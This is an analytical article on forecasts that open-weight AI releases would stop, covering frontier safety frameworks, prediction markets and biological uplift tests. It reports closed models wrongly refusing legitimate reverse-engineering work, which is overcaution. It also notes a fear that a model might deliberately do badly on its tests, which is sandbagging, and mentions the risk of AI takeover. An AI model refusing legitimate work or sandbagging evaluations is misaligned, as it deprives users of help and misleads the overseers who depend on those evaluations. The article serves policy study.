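# Forecasts that open-weight AI releases would stop at dangerous capability levels

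## What open-weight release is, and what would count as a stop

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's own service or approved partners. The strongest systems from OpenAI and Anthropic are closed. Other developers, most of them Chinese, publish open-weight models that trail the leaders. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a Tsinghua University master's thesis, cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the lag is between six months and a year.

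Many forecasters and some developers expected developers near the frontier to stop publishing their models' parameters once models could materially help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Here, "near the frontier" means within about a year of the strongest models of the day, open or closed. The forecast assumed that a test would find a dangerous ability in a model, that the finding would trigger a rule the developer had already written, that the developer would keep the model's parameters private, and that other developers and governments would then do the same. Judging the forecast requires care because "stop" can mean at least four different things.

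### What a download contains

A language model produces its answers by running the user's text through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called its weights, or parameters. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's predictions are good. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). The computing needed to train a model this large is very expensive, but the finished weights are just a set of files that can be copied for almost nothing.

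Open-weight is a narrower term than open source. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a study for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, distinguishes the two because developers who publish weights often withhold the training data and much of the code. Without those, outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch or check how it was made. They can still use it and train it further for their own purposes, so the weights are the part that matters for misuse.

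Someone who uses a closed model never holds these files. They send questions to the model, which runs on servers that the developer controls, and get answers back. The developer can therefore add safeguards (refusal training, filters and account monitoring) to keep the model from giving harmful help. It can also tighten a filter overnight, cut off a customer, or shut the system down. In 2026, for example, Anthropic found that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned and reported the accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic could do this partly because Claude runs on a system it oversees.

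Users run a downloaded model on their own computers or on those of a company they hire. Few people own machines that can run a model as large as Kimi K3, and Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* sensibly limits its account of what anyone can do with open weights to people with the necessary computing power. But users can rent computing power, and the model's developer has no say in who rents it.

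### Why nobody can take a release back

Deleting the original files does not remove the copies other people have downloaded. The usual example is Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that was found after its release to be capable of producing child sexual abuse material. Its distributors eventually withdrew it, but it still circulates widely, as Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* recounts. A developer that finds a fault in a published model can release a better version, but users don't have to switch to it. Licences also offer little protection. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese users used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which the licence expressly forbade.

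The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. Misuse of a hosted service leaves traces on the developer's servers, where staff or automatic filters may notice them, while misuse of a private copy leaves none there. Late in 2025, Transformer could find few concrete cases of people using models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, to cause serious harm. That is somewhat reassuring, but some misuse could have gone unseen. Özcan and colleagues similarly argue that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is poor evidence that open-weight models in general are safe.

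Filters and account monitoring are part of the developer's service, so they don't apply to a downloaded model. Refusal training is included in the download because it consists of adjustments to the weights, but people who can adjust the weights further can weaken or remove it. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-intentioned users accidentally degraded a model's safety training while adapting it to harmless tasks. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless". That goes further than the evidence, since refusals still stop people who ask casually, but it is close to right for determined users.

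So a developer has to take any precautions before publication. In a policy dated December 2026, DeepSeek commits to testing models without service-level safeguards when it is considering them for open release, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Approval to offer a model through DeepSeek's website will not count as approval to publish its files.

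Irreversibility also has a benefit, because nobody can withdraw an open model from the people who rely on it or decide for them which uses are legitimate. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the main site where developers post open models, closed models refused to help Hugging Face's investigators with reverse engineering because their guardrails wrongly flagged the work as an attack. The company used open-weight models instead, CBS News reports.

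### Uplift, thresholds and frameworks

Uplift is the added success that a person has at a harmful task with the model, compared with the same person without it. Since nobody can attempt a task for the first time twice, researchers who measure uplift usually compare two similar groups. Suppose 5 of 100 untrained volunteers complete a laboratory task with a search engine alone, and 15 of another 100 complete it with a model as well. The uplift is ten percentage points. It is also a tripling, which sounds a good deal worse. (How much a release adds to what people can already get from other models and sources is a separate quantity, marginal risk.)

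How much a model helps depends on who is using it. A novice may gain most from patient explanation of basic steps, and in 2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all warned that their models were close to being able to help novices develop biological weapons. An expert may instead gain speed, or help with a problem outside their specialism. Anthropic faced this concern in February 2026, when it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would assist "moderately-resourced state programs" in developing weapons of mass destruction. Zhang, who reports that episode, fairly complains that developers often do not say which users they mean, because we can infer little about schoolchildren or weapons scientists from a finding of "no significant uplift" for biology graduates.

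A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add protections or withhold a model. Zhang's example of a high threshold being applied is Anthropic's Mythos, which the company kept from general release because of cybersecurity concerns. At a lower threshold, a company might admit only verified users. These graded responses suit a hosted service, but a developer that posts a model's weights for anyone to download has fewer options. It can change the model before release, offer it only as a service, or publish the weights and lose control of the model.

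In frontier safety frameworks, developers set out their thresholds and what they will do on reaching them. The AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 made these frameworks normal for large AI companies. They are if-then promises, and Zhang notes that their effect in practice remains largely untested, particularly under competitive pressure. Under DeepSeek's December 2026 policy, for example, the company may publish a model that is weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model in a given risk area. A model that equals or beats that reference needs extra analysis, mitigation and approval. If a model reaches the level of the global frontier, the top tier, DeepSeek will publish it only with documented evidence that it falls below the company's own red lines by a sufficient margin. At least on paper, requiring evidence of safety prevents a developer from publishing after a weak or careless test, which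 a promise to withhold a model only if a test finds danger would allow.

### Four things "stopped" could mean

The narrowest claim is that one developer has withheld one model, meaning it has decided to keep the weights private. The same company might publish its next model a month later. DeepSeek's policy provides for such decisions, but Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that the company has not yet announced closing any particular model.

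A developer can also withhold the weights of its strongest models while it goes on publishing smaller ones. In November 2026 Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company behind the Qwen models, launched Qwen4-Max without weights and promised smaller versions of the series soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Alibaba still ranks among the most open developers in the world by number of releases, even though its flagship is closed.

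In a general stop, no developer publishes near-frontier weights. This is a far more demanding condition, because a single holdout defeats it and nothing at present obliges developers to agree. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company can freely publish a model of a kind that another considers too dangerous to release. Developers could still release hundreds of small and outdated open models during a general stop. It would also be hard to recognise at first, because developers release large models at intervals, and a month or two without one would be weak evidence of a stop.

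Finally, a government could ban publishing weights or sending them abroad. A ban binds only people within one jurisdiction, so many weights could still be published elsewhere. A government can also have the power to ban releases without using it. China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export limits on advanced AI in October 2026, and alarmed headlines followed, but the ministry also promised automatic licensing for cases that involve open-source development. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is not stopping open releases but is making clear that it can.

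### Three causes, and when a forecast comes true

The forecasters expected releases to stop because of a dangerous test result. Evidence for that cause would be an evaluation that predates the decision, together with a rule that required withholding the weights after such a result. A company's own explanation is weaker evidence, because calling a model "too dangerous to release" makes it look impressive and sounds better than admitting that the company wants people to pay for it.

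A company can withhold a model's weights for commercial reasons, without any test for dangerous capabilities, because giving away its best system leaves it less to sell. In September 2025, Alibaba launched a major model, Qwen3-Max, without releasing its weights. Jordamøn (2026), in *The open-source runway*, links that shift to the company's goal of $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years. Alibaba said it would keep offering open models in "developer-friendly sizes" and reserve the most capable versions for paying customers.

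The remaining cause is a government order, which can be hard to separate from the first cause because officials may act out of the same fears as the forecasters. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry justified the October draft by the risk that non-state actors could turn AI against critical infrastructure. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, lists the draft's thresholds for large models as 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. These thresholds measure size and rank, not uplift, so an order based on them could block a model that no one had found to be dangerous.

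An event therefore confirms a forecast only if both the outcome and the cause match what the forecaster described. If someone predicted that biological tests would cause a general stop, one withheld model is at most a sign that the mechanism can work. If a company withholds the weights of its flagship model to protect its revenue, the forecaster gets no credit, even if the result resembles the prediction.

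Real cases will be less clear-cut. Alibaba added stronger security measures to Qwen4-Max after incidents that had raised concern about open-weight models, and it launched the model a month after the export draft appeared, so all three causes could apply. The useful question is whether Alibaba would have published the weights if the tests had found no problems and the ministry had said nothing. Its conduct since 2025 suggests not, but this is an inference from a pattern, and Alibaba may have had more than one reason.

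### Main events, May 2024 to December 2026

- May 2024: the AI Seoul Summit made frontier safety frameworks a common commitment among AI companies.
- January 2025: DeepSeek published the weights of R1, its reasoning model, as Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) recounts.
- August 2025: OpenAI released open-weight models of its own.
- September 2025: Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max without weights.
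- December 2025: DeepSeek published V3.2 and, as Transformer noted, reported no safety tests.
- April 2026: DeepSeek released a first version of V4 for anyone to download, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026).
- 27 July 2026: Moonshot uploaded the full weights of Kimi K3, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* records.
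- August 2026: DeepSeek released the weights of V4 Pro amid talk in Washington of banning Chinese open-weight models, which KrASIA's *Why open-weight AI is the new frontier in the US-China tech race* describes.
- 16 October 2026: China's commerce ministry issued its draft export limits and required companies to register covered exports at once, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).
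- 16 November 2026: Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without weights.
- 3 December 2026: DeepSeek published its conditions for releasing its strongest models.
- 4 December 2026: Alibaba opened a smaller model from the new series, Qwen4-35B-A3B, TechNode reported.

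## Who forecast a stop, and on what reasoning

Hardly anyone who expected open releases to end gave a probability or a date, and they often disagreed about the cause. Some thought developers would stop because their own models frightened them. Others expected a government to step in after an attack, or open models to fall so far behind that nobody would need to stop them.

### Early warnings from OpenAI and Meta

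In an early email that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, wrote that it would make sense for the company to become less open as it got closer to building AI. He was worried about a "hard takeoff", a very rapid jump in an AI system's abilities. He argued that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous group with plenty of hardware to build the unsafe kind. In the short term he favoured sharing, because it helped OpenAI to recruit.

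Sutskever made a firmer prediction in March 2023, just after GPT-4 came out. Business Insider reports that he told The Verge it would at some point be quite easy to do a great deal of harm with these models, and that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone" that open-sourcing AI was unwise. Fortune (2023) reports that he called OpenAI's earlier openness flatly wrong. But he also told Fortune (2023), in the same week, that the company was keeping GPT-4's details secret primarily because of competition. His danger argument may still be right, but OpenAI already had another reason for secrecy. A speaker at Stanford distinguished the two reasons (STVP, 2024). He said that companies have commercial incentives against openness in the near term, while the danger argument concerns a later AI so powerful that someone could simply tell it to create something biological.

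Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta was then the best-known American publisher of open weights, wrote in 2024 that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future". Fortune (2025) noted that he had also left room for exceptions. On 18 April 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had not committed Meta to releasing everything. If a model's abilities changed qualitatively and Meta felt it would be irresponsible to publish it, he said, "then we won't".

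Patel asked Zuckerberg what sort of change he had in mind. Zuckerberg found this hard to answer in the abstract, but said the test would be whether Meta could mitigate a bad behaviour, since any product has some. Patel pointed out that people who download a model can train the mitigations away, and gave the example of a model that could look at a Petri dish and explain why a smallpox sample had failed to grow. Zuckerberg agreed that this was a problem, but he worried more about one untrustworthy government or company having a much stronger AI than everyone else. He thought wide distribution would strengthen the world's defences, as it had with open-source software, but said he didn't know whether the same would be true of biological weapons.

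Patel also wanted Meta to write down in advance which findings would rule out a release. Zuckerberg called this a fair point but said the company was concentrating on present harms such as fraud and violence. He was optimistic that Meta could keep publishing for the foreseeable future. His statement supports the forecast only weakly, because he named a condition without saying how anyone would tell when it was met.

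### Aschenbrenner's forecast was about secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is often listed among those who expected open models to fade. In his 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that open models were "pretty good" because until recently everyone had published their methods. The leading laboratories had since stopped publishing them, and he thought their private discoveries would soon be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger. He therefore expected "far more divergence" between the proprietary frontier and open models, unless the laboratories leaked their secrets.

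This forecast could come true without a dangerous test result or a decision to withhold anything, because developers outside the leading few could publish every model they made and still fall behind. Aschenbrenner did worry about terrorists and rogue states getting dangerous weights, but in that part of his argument his concern was theft from closed laboratories, which he wanted to adopt military-grade security.

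Aschenbrenner's forecast has fared badly so far. A 2025 forum post, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...*, cited an Epoch AI estimate that open models were only about a year behind closed ones. Edison, a software engineer who keeps a scorecard of Aschenbrenner's predictions, marks this one wrong but would reconsider if the gap widened beyond about 18 months for two generations of models. That condition seems fair, since a secret can take a while to become valuable.

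### Greenblatt: a higher bar than helping novices

In mid-2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considered what should happen once open models could help amateurs make biological weapons. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4 and said it could not rule out the model significantly helping people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Greenblatt thought that other companies had similar models or soon would.

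He guessed it was "somewhat unlikely" that large AI companies or governments would want to keep releasing weights once models could substantially speed up AI research (he suggests making algorithmic progress perhaps 1.5 times faster), replicate and adapt on their own, or substantially speed up research into biological weapons. He added that a developer might underestimate its own model, and that economic incentives could in principle favour release at any level of ability. He did not predict that releases would stop when models could help novices, so a near-frontier release that does so doesn't count against his forecast.

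For the novice level, he instead estimated how many deaths open models would add. He compared a world where such models are open with one where only closed models have the ability and good safeguards prevent people from using it for weapons. He thought the open world would have about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation. Most years could pass without any deaths from this cause, but the average is high because of an added chance, "somewhat more than 0.1% per year", of a pandemic like COVID-19, which by his figure killed about 30 million people.

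Multiplying the two stated inputs gives 0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 deaths a year, less than a third of his total. The "somewhat more" accounts for part of the difference. His main explanation is that the harm has a heavy tail, with a few outcomes far worse than the typical one contributing much of the average. An engineered pandemic could kill many more people than COVID-19 did, and one well-publicised attack could inspire others, as mass shootings have in the United States. For illustration, an added chance of 0.2% and an average toll of 50 million would give 100,000 deaths a year. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the tail, about which there is little evidence.

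One reader thought Greenblatt's figure of 0.1% was too low. Others doubted that many people want to kill on this scale, since a determined terrorist could already do great damage without a biological weapon and this rarely happens. Greenblatt agreed that the main uncertainty was the number of at least slightly competent bioterrorists. He understood his estimate to be similar to that of experts in the field.

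At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths a year cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. Greenblatt doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights, compared with offering the same model through a company's service, were that large. He would judge release harmful on those grounds alone, but he argued that people worried about existential risk should not campaign against it.

His reason was that he worried much more about AI systems taking control from humans, which he thought roughly 30% likely. He put expected deaths from that and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. Open weights let researchers outside the companies study a model's internals, retrain it freely and work with versions that don't refuse requests. They also show the public what AI can do. He thought both effects would slightly reduce the danger of a takeover. Twenty per cent of eight billion people is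 1.6 billion, so 100,000 deaths from a year of open releases would be offset if the releases lowered the 1.6 billion by one part in 16,000. On his figures, almost any plausible benefit to safety research outweighs those deaths. Anyone who puts the risk of takeover at a hundredth of his figure would need a benefit a hundred times larger, and might reasonably reach the opposite conclusion.

The benefit to research is also open to doubt. One critic looked for safety research using DeepSeek's large models and found very little. Researchers mostly used much smaller models, which developers could keep releasing while withholding their largest. Greenblatt tentatively agreed, though he expected large open models to become more useful as tools for working with them improved. He also conceded that the case for open weights would weaken considerably if companies gave outside researchers better access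 to closed models.

His other reason was political. Open-weight models are popular, and he thought that opposing them at this stage would take a lot of resources to fight releases that were probably beneficial on balance. He was not persuaded that an early fight would set a useful precedent for more dangerous models. But he wouldn't campaign for release either, because release would exact "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, and he considered it aggressive for a company to impose that on everyone. He preferred to press developers to keep their existing promises, to remove virology from training data and to support screening of DNA orders.

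### Alexander: a ban after the first serious attack

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Scott Alexander predicted that open weights would probably prove unsustainable and that governments would ban them after something went wrong. He gave no probability, but wrote that it would shock him if defenders avoided even a small disaster.

He bases this on how the public has reacted to earlier dangers. He argues that after 9/11 and COVID-19, people who had refused to make small sacrifices in advance demanded drastic measures. He expects criminals to use open models for hacking, causing billions of dollars in damage, after which "everyone will panic and ban open-weights AI". He expects a similar reaction to biological attacks. The median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one, and he expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them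 a thousand times as effective. He thinks an AI-assisted anthrax mailing that killed two people instead of one would be enough to make a government act.

Alexander raises the best objection to this. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody might attempt an attack during the short period when models are only slightly dangerous. The first warning could then be a catastrophe. He replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone should get people's attention.

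A panic about open weights would require somebody to blame them for an attack, but investigators might never learn that a downloaded model had helped, because its misuse leaves no record with the developer. Alexander also writes as though one government could act for everyone, though he notes that the best open-weight models are Chinese. For releases to stop everywhere, the attack would have to frighten the Chinese government as well as the American one.

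Anton Leicht shares his view of governments. In *Locked Down*, Leicht argues that states will drop their attachment to liberty and the wide diffusion of technology once the danger is visible enough. He treats the "Crypto Wars", in which governments tried and failed to keep strong encryption out of public hands, as one of the few times modern states failed to lock a technology down. That exception is awkward for his argument, because model weights, like encryption programs, are files that people can copy. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026), Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues make nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack might occur, and note that developers and government institutes now treat one as a credible concern. Users of the play-money prediction site Manifold gave a 62% chance of a disaster by 2028 caused by open-source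 developers doing unsafe things with AI, according to a February 2026 list on Mantic. That wording could cover accidents as well as attacks.

### The expectation that Beijing would close Chinese models

DeepSeek's R1 prompted a separate forecast in January 2025. Graham Webster wrote in Tech Policy Press in August 2026 that observers had speculated ever since that China's government would force its companies to become more closed. Observers did not agree on what would trigger this, and Webster considered two possible triggers.

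One theory is that dissidents would use open models to get round censorship and organise against the Communist Party. Webster thought this unlikely, because identity checks and surveillance already cover the platforms on which anyone could reach large numbers of Chinese people, and the strongest models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. The other theory is that attackers would use the models against Chinese computer systems. He thought this entirely possible, though it had evidently not yet led Beijing to act.

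Webster reasons that officials could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K3, and therefore did not regard either as an unacceptable risk. This may overstate how much they deliberated, since a government can also fail to act because its ministries have not agreed. His broader view, that Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not settled how to balance them, is consistent with the export draft that followed in October.

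### Why others expected releases to continue

Forecasts that releases would continue rest largely on financial reasons. Zuckerberg told Patel that releasing models could save Meta money, as publishing its server and data-centre designs had. The industry had standardised on those designs, and the higher volume had made the equipment cheaper, saving Meta billions of dollars. If outsiders found a way to run its models 10% more cheaply, Meta would save a large amount, because it would be spending tens of billions of dollars. He said open models would also keep Meta from depending on a few AI companies as it depended on Apple and Google for mobile phones. Meta's licence required the largest cloud companies to negotiate with it if they wanted to resell its models.

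Chipmakers and cloud companies benefit from free models because people need computing to run them. When a company makes a companion product cheap to sell more of its own, economists call it "commoditising the complement". Greenblatt cited this incentive as a reason why releases might continue at any level of danger. Microsoft, Nvidia, Intel and Amazon, which all sell computing in some form, were among the signatories of a July 2026 letter supporting open weights, according to Alexander.

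Zuckerberg gave a commercial reason to stop in the same conversation as the safety reason. Asked whether he would publish a model that cost $10 billion and was totally safe, he answered, "As long as it's helping us then yeah." He explained that if the model itself became the product, Meta would be undercutting itself by giving it away. The commercial reason would be easier to detect from inside the company than the safety reason.

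Webster explains that Chinese start-ups had their own motives for releasing models openly. Open release brought them attention, investors and staff. It also suited companies that had too few advanced chips to serve millions of users while training their next models, because users who download a model supply their own computing power.

State of AI's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* predicts that a major laboratory will return to open-sourcing frontier models to win over the US administration. The prediction clearly succeeds only if the laboratory releases, or commits to release, a model at or near the frontier and explicitly justifies doing so by American competitiveness or policy. OpenAI's open models of August 2025 don't count, since they came before the prediction and were a tier below the frontier. Manifold users gave the prediction a 15% chance in the Mantic list, but gave 70% to the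 much weaker claim that OpenAI would release another open-source language model before the end of 2026.

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, by Jamie Dborin, who founded the AI company Doubleword, extrapolates from a trend. Dborin measured how long open models took to match the earlier scores of closed ones on a composite benchmark, and used this to predict the day an open model would reach the frontier. The method assumes that developers will keep publishing their weights, which is the point in dispute. On 3 December, the date Dborin had forecast, DeepSeek published its conditions for withholding its strongest weights.

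The 2025 forum post on AI scenarios criticised *AI 2027*, a widely read account of how superintelligence might arrive, for leaving out open models without explaining why they would disappear. It argued that if open models trail by a year, any ability that frightens the leading company in 2027 reaches the public in 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, replied that some minor laboratory might publish the equivalent of a February 2027 closed model in 2028. He called this "not at all guaranteed", partly because of the obvious risks, but thought it would matter little because by then an army of superintelligent systems would be able to find terrorists and counter whatever they released. The disagreement is mainly about how fast AI will progress. If progress is as fast as Kokotajlo supposes, a one-year lag would leave open models far behind closed ones, but if it is slower, the public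 would get dangerous models before anyone had the defences.

### What the prediction sites measured

Forecasting sites supply most of the probabilities, but few of their questions are about a stop. *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) is a set of Metaculus questions, each about a different year. The 2024 question resolved No. In December 2024, Metaculus users gave a 15% chance of Yes for 2025, 25% for 2026 and 30% for 2028. The 2025 question resolved Yes, and Metaculus annulled the 2026 question. The 2028 question remained open after that.

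The answer to such a question can be No because developers withheld their models or because the published ones weren't good enough. The 2024 answer came long before any developer reported crossing a biological threshold, so it doesn't support the forecast of a stop. The rising probabilities suggest that forecasters expected open models to become more competitive. They gave 2028 the highest probability of the three, which they could hardly have done if they thought a stop likely by then.

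Metaculus' *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable* (2023) used the original GPT-4 as a fixed standard. It resolved Yes because the public could download a model that matched GPT-4 before 1 January 2025, and the final forecast was 99%. Open developers had caught up with a model from March 2023, which was no longer near the frontier by then. In October 2024, forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2028, will powerful open-source AI be regulated more tightly* gave a 25% chance that new US law would regulate powerful open-source AI more tightly than closed AI, but only ten people had forecast.

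Manifold users predicted the lag between open and closed models. One market, as Mantic reproduces it, defines X as the release date of the best open model and Y as the release date of the earliest closed model that matched it. Traders put the difference in 2027 at 9.3 months on average, with a 26% chance of more than a year. The market was very thin, and its definition could not detect a general stop in open releases. If the best open model came out in June, six months after the closed model it matched, and nobody ever published another open model, the measured delay would stay at six months.

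A second market was on Alexander's prediction, made in response to *AI 2027*, that open models would remain at least a year behind. It stood at 72% in February 2026, though a commenter on Mantic argued that the gap had not exceeded eight months since mid-2023.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Probability given | Expected cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever, March 2023 (Business Insider) | Within a few years everyone will see that open-sourcing AI is unwise | None | Models make it easy to do great harm |
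| Zuckerberg, April 2024 (Patel) | Meta will stop if publishing becomes irresponsible; optimistic for now | None | A "qualitative change" that Meta cannot mitigate |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 (*Situational Awareness*) | Open models fall much further behind | None | Leading laboratories keep their methods secret |
| Metaculus users, October 2024 (Metaculus) | New US law regulates powerful open AI more tightly than closed AI before 2028 | 25% | Legislation |
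| Metaculus users, December 2024 (Metaculus) | A frontier open-source model exists on 1 January | 15% for 2025, 25% for 2026, 30% for 2028 | None specified |
| Various observers, from January 2025 (Tech Policy Press) | Beijing forces Chinese AI to become more closed | None | Political control or security |
| Greenblatt, mid-2025 | Large companies and governments are unlikely to want to keep releasing | "Somewhat unlikely" to continue | AI that speeds up AI or weapons research, or replicates itself |
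| Kokotajlo, 2025 (reply to the forum post) | A minor laboratory may publish a 2027-level model in 2028 | "Not at all guaranteed" | Obvious risks, and fast progress elsewhere |
| State of AI, after August 2025 | A major laboratory returns to open frontier models | 15% on Manifold, February 2026 | Winning over the US administration |
| Alexander, August 2026 (Astral Codex Ten) | Governments ban open weights | None | A first serious hack or AI-assisted attack |
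| Dborin, before December 2026 | A frontier open model arrives on 3 December 2026 | None | Continuation of the trend |

### From one worried developer to a general stop

A general stop for the reason that Sutskever gave, with no government order, depends on five conditions:

1. A developer that would normally publish its weights builds a near-frontier model.
2. Tests detect the dangerous ability.
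3. The developer judges the risk of release unacceptable.
4. It withholds the weights.
5. Every other developer with a comparable model does the same.

The evidence for the opening condition is good. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, shorter than the estimate Zhang cited. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, lagged by six to seven months in cyber abilities.

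It is less certain that developers would detect the danger. Greenblatt allowed that they might underestimate their models, and one of his critics feared that a capable model would deliberately do badly on its tests, leading its developer to release a dangerous model it believed was harmless. A developer that does find the danger may still decide that openness is worth it. Zuckerberg thought concentrated power could be a much bigger risk, and Greenblatt thought release would probably be beneficial overall, even though he expected a terrible toll at the novice level. To stop, a company that depends on openness for its customers and investors would also have to give them up.

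If each of those three steps (detecting the danger, judging it unacceptable and withholding the weights) has a 90% chance of happening given the one before, a single developer would withhold the weights 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Six developers with the same odds, deciding independently, would all withhold them only 15% of the time.

A general stop is unlikely mainly because every developer would have to withhold its weights. If six developers each independently have an 80% chance of withholding, the chance that all six do so is 26%. Raising each developer's chance to 95% brings the total to 74%, which still leaves about one chance in four that at least one publishes. For a general stop to be 90% likely, each developer would need about a 98% chance of withholding.

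These calculations assume that each company decides independently. A government order breaks that assumption because it acts on all of them together. If there is a 60% chance that an order binds all six developers, and each has an even chance of withholding without one, each developer still withholds 80% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5). But all six withhold 61% of the time, up from the earlier 26%, and nearly all of that 61% comes from the order. Alexander's forecast, which relies on a frightened government, can therefore reach a general stop more easily than one that relies on each developer's conscience.

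But an order binds only the developers under the government's authority. If it covers four Chinese developers and the other two each decide independently to stop with the same 80% probability, the chance of a general stop falls to 40%.

A respected developer that withholds a model and explains why may also persuade other companies to examine their own models more closely. But each withdrawal makes the remaining publishers more valuable to users who want open weights, so the last one has the most to gain by continuing to publish. Developers also face the decision again with every generation of models. If there is a 74% chance that six developers all withhold in a given round, and the rounds are independent, the chance that they all withhold for four rounds is about 30%.

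## What biological tests showed

Researchers cannot test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon by asking them to make one, so they use substitute tests. The quickest of these resemble the real task least. A developer can test a model on exam questions within hours. Having specialists probe it for dangerous help takes longer, and a trial that compares people with and without the model can take months.

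### Exam questions

The best-known biological exam is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It asks about problems in virology laboratories that scientists mostly learn to fix through practice. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model scores only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect one. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right about once in 16 attempts and a ten-statement question about once in 1,000, so the average of about 22% that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) reports for expert virologists is well above chance.

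*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that by 2025 the leading reasoning model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even within the experts' own specialities. Scores have since risen, according to Anterola and colleagues, from about 35% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to about 52% for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026.

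A high score on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is evidence of what a model knows, but only indirect evidence of whether a novice using it could ask the right question, notice when the answer is wrong and carry out the advice by hand.

### Specialists and planning trials

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge how much difference it would make. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, an Amazon study, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) value this method for discovering dangers. But they consider it weak evidence of whether a model makes non-experts more capable in general, because it has no comparison group.

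In a planning trial, some participants write a plan for a hypothetical attack using only the internet, others also use a model, and experts grade the plans without knowing which participants had a model. The research organisation RAND ran an early version with 15 teams and models from the summer of 2023, and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' plans. Participants never enter a laboratory, so the graders can only estimate whether a plan would work.

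### The announcements of 2025

Anthropic found no evidence in a 2024 experiment that Claude improved people's performance on basic biology procedures, according to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026). In a later trial, participants had up to two days to draft a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons, using either the internet alone or Claude with its usual protections switched off. People using the Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored higher and made fewer of the errors the graders thought important.

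Anthropic reported that the group using Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet-only group, well below the fivefold gain it treated as a marker of significant additional risk. A fivefold gain was impossible in this test, because the internet-only group scored 25%. Anthropic still could not rule out that the model would significantly help novices, so in May 2025 it activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which include automatic filters on requests and answers.

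OpenAI took a similar step in July, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the agent as "High" in biology, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It did the same with GPT-5 in August, though it said it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 had reached that level, as Anterola and colleagues record. OpenAI judged that gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released that month, fell below High.

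Neither company claimed to have found the danger. Both added protections because of a doubt.

### The laboratory trial

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether AI models help novices with physical laboratory work. They published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience and worked through 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the strongest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

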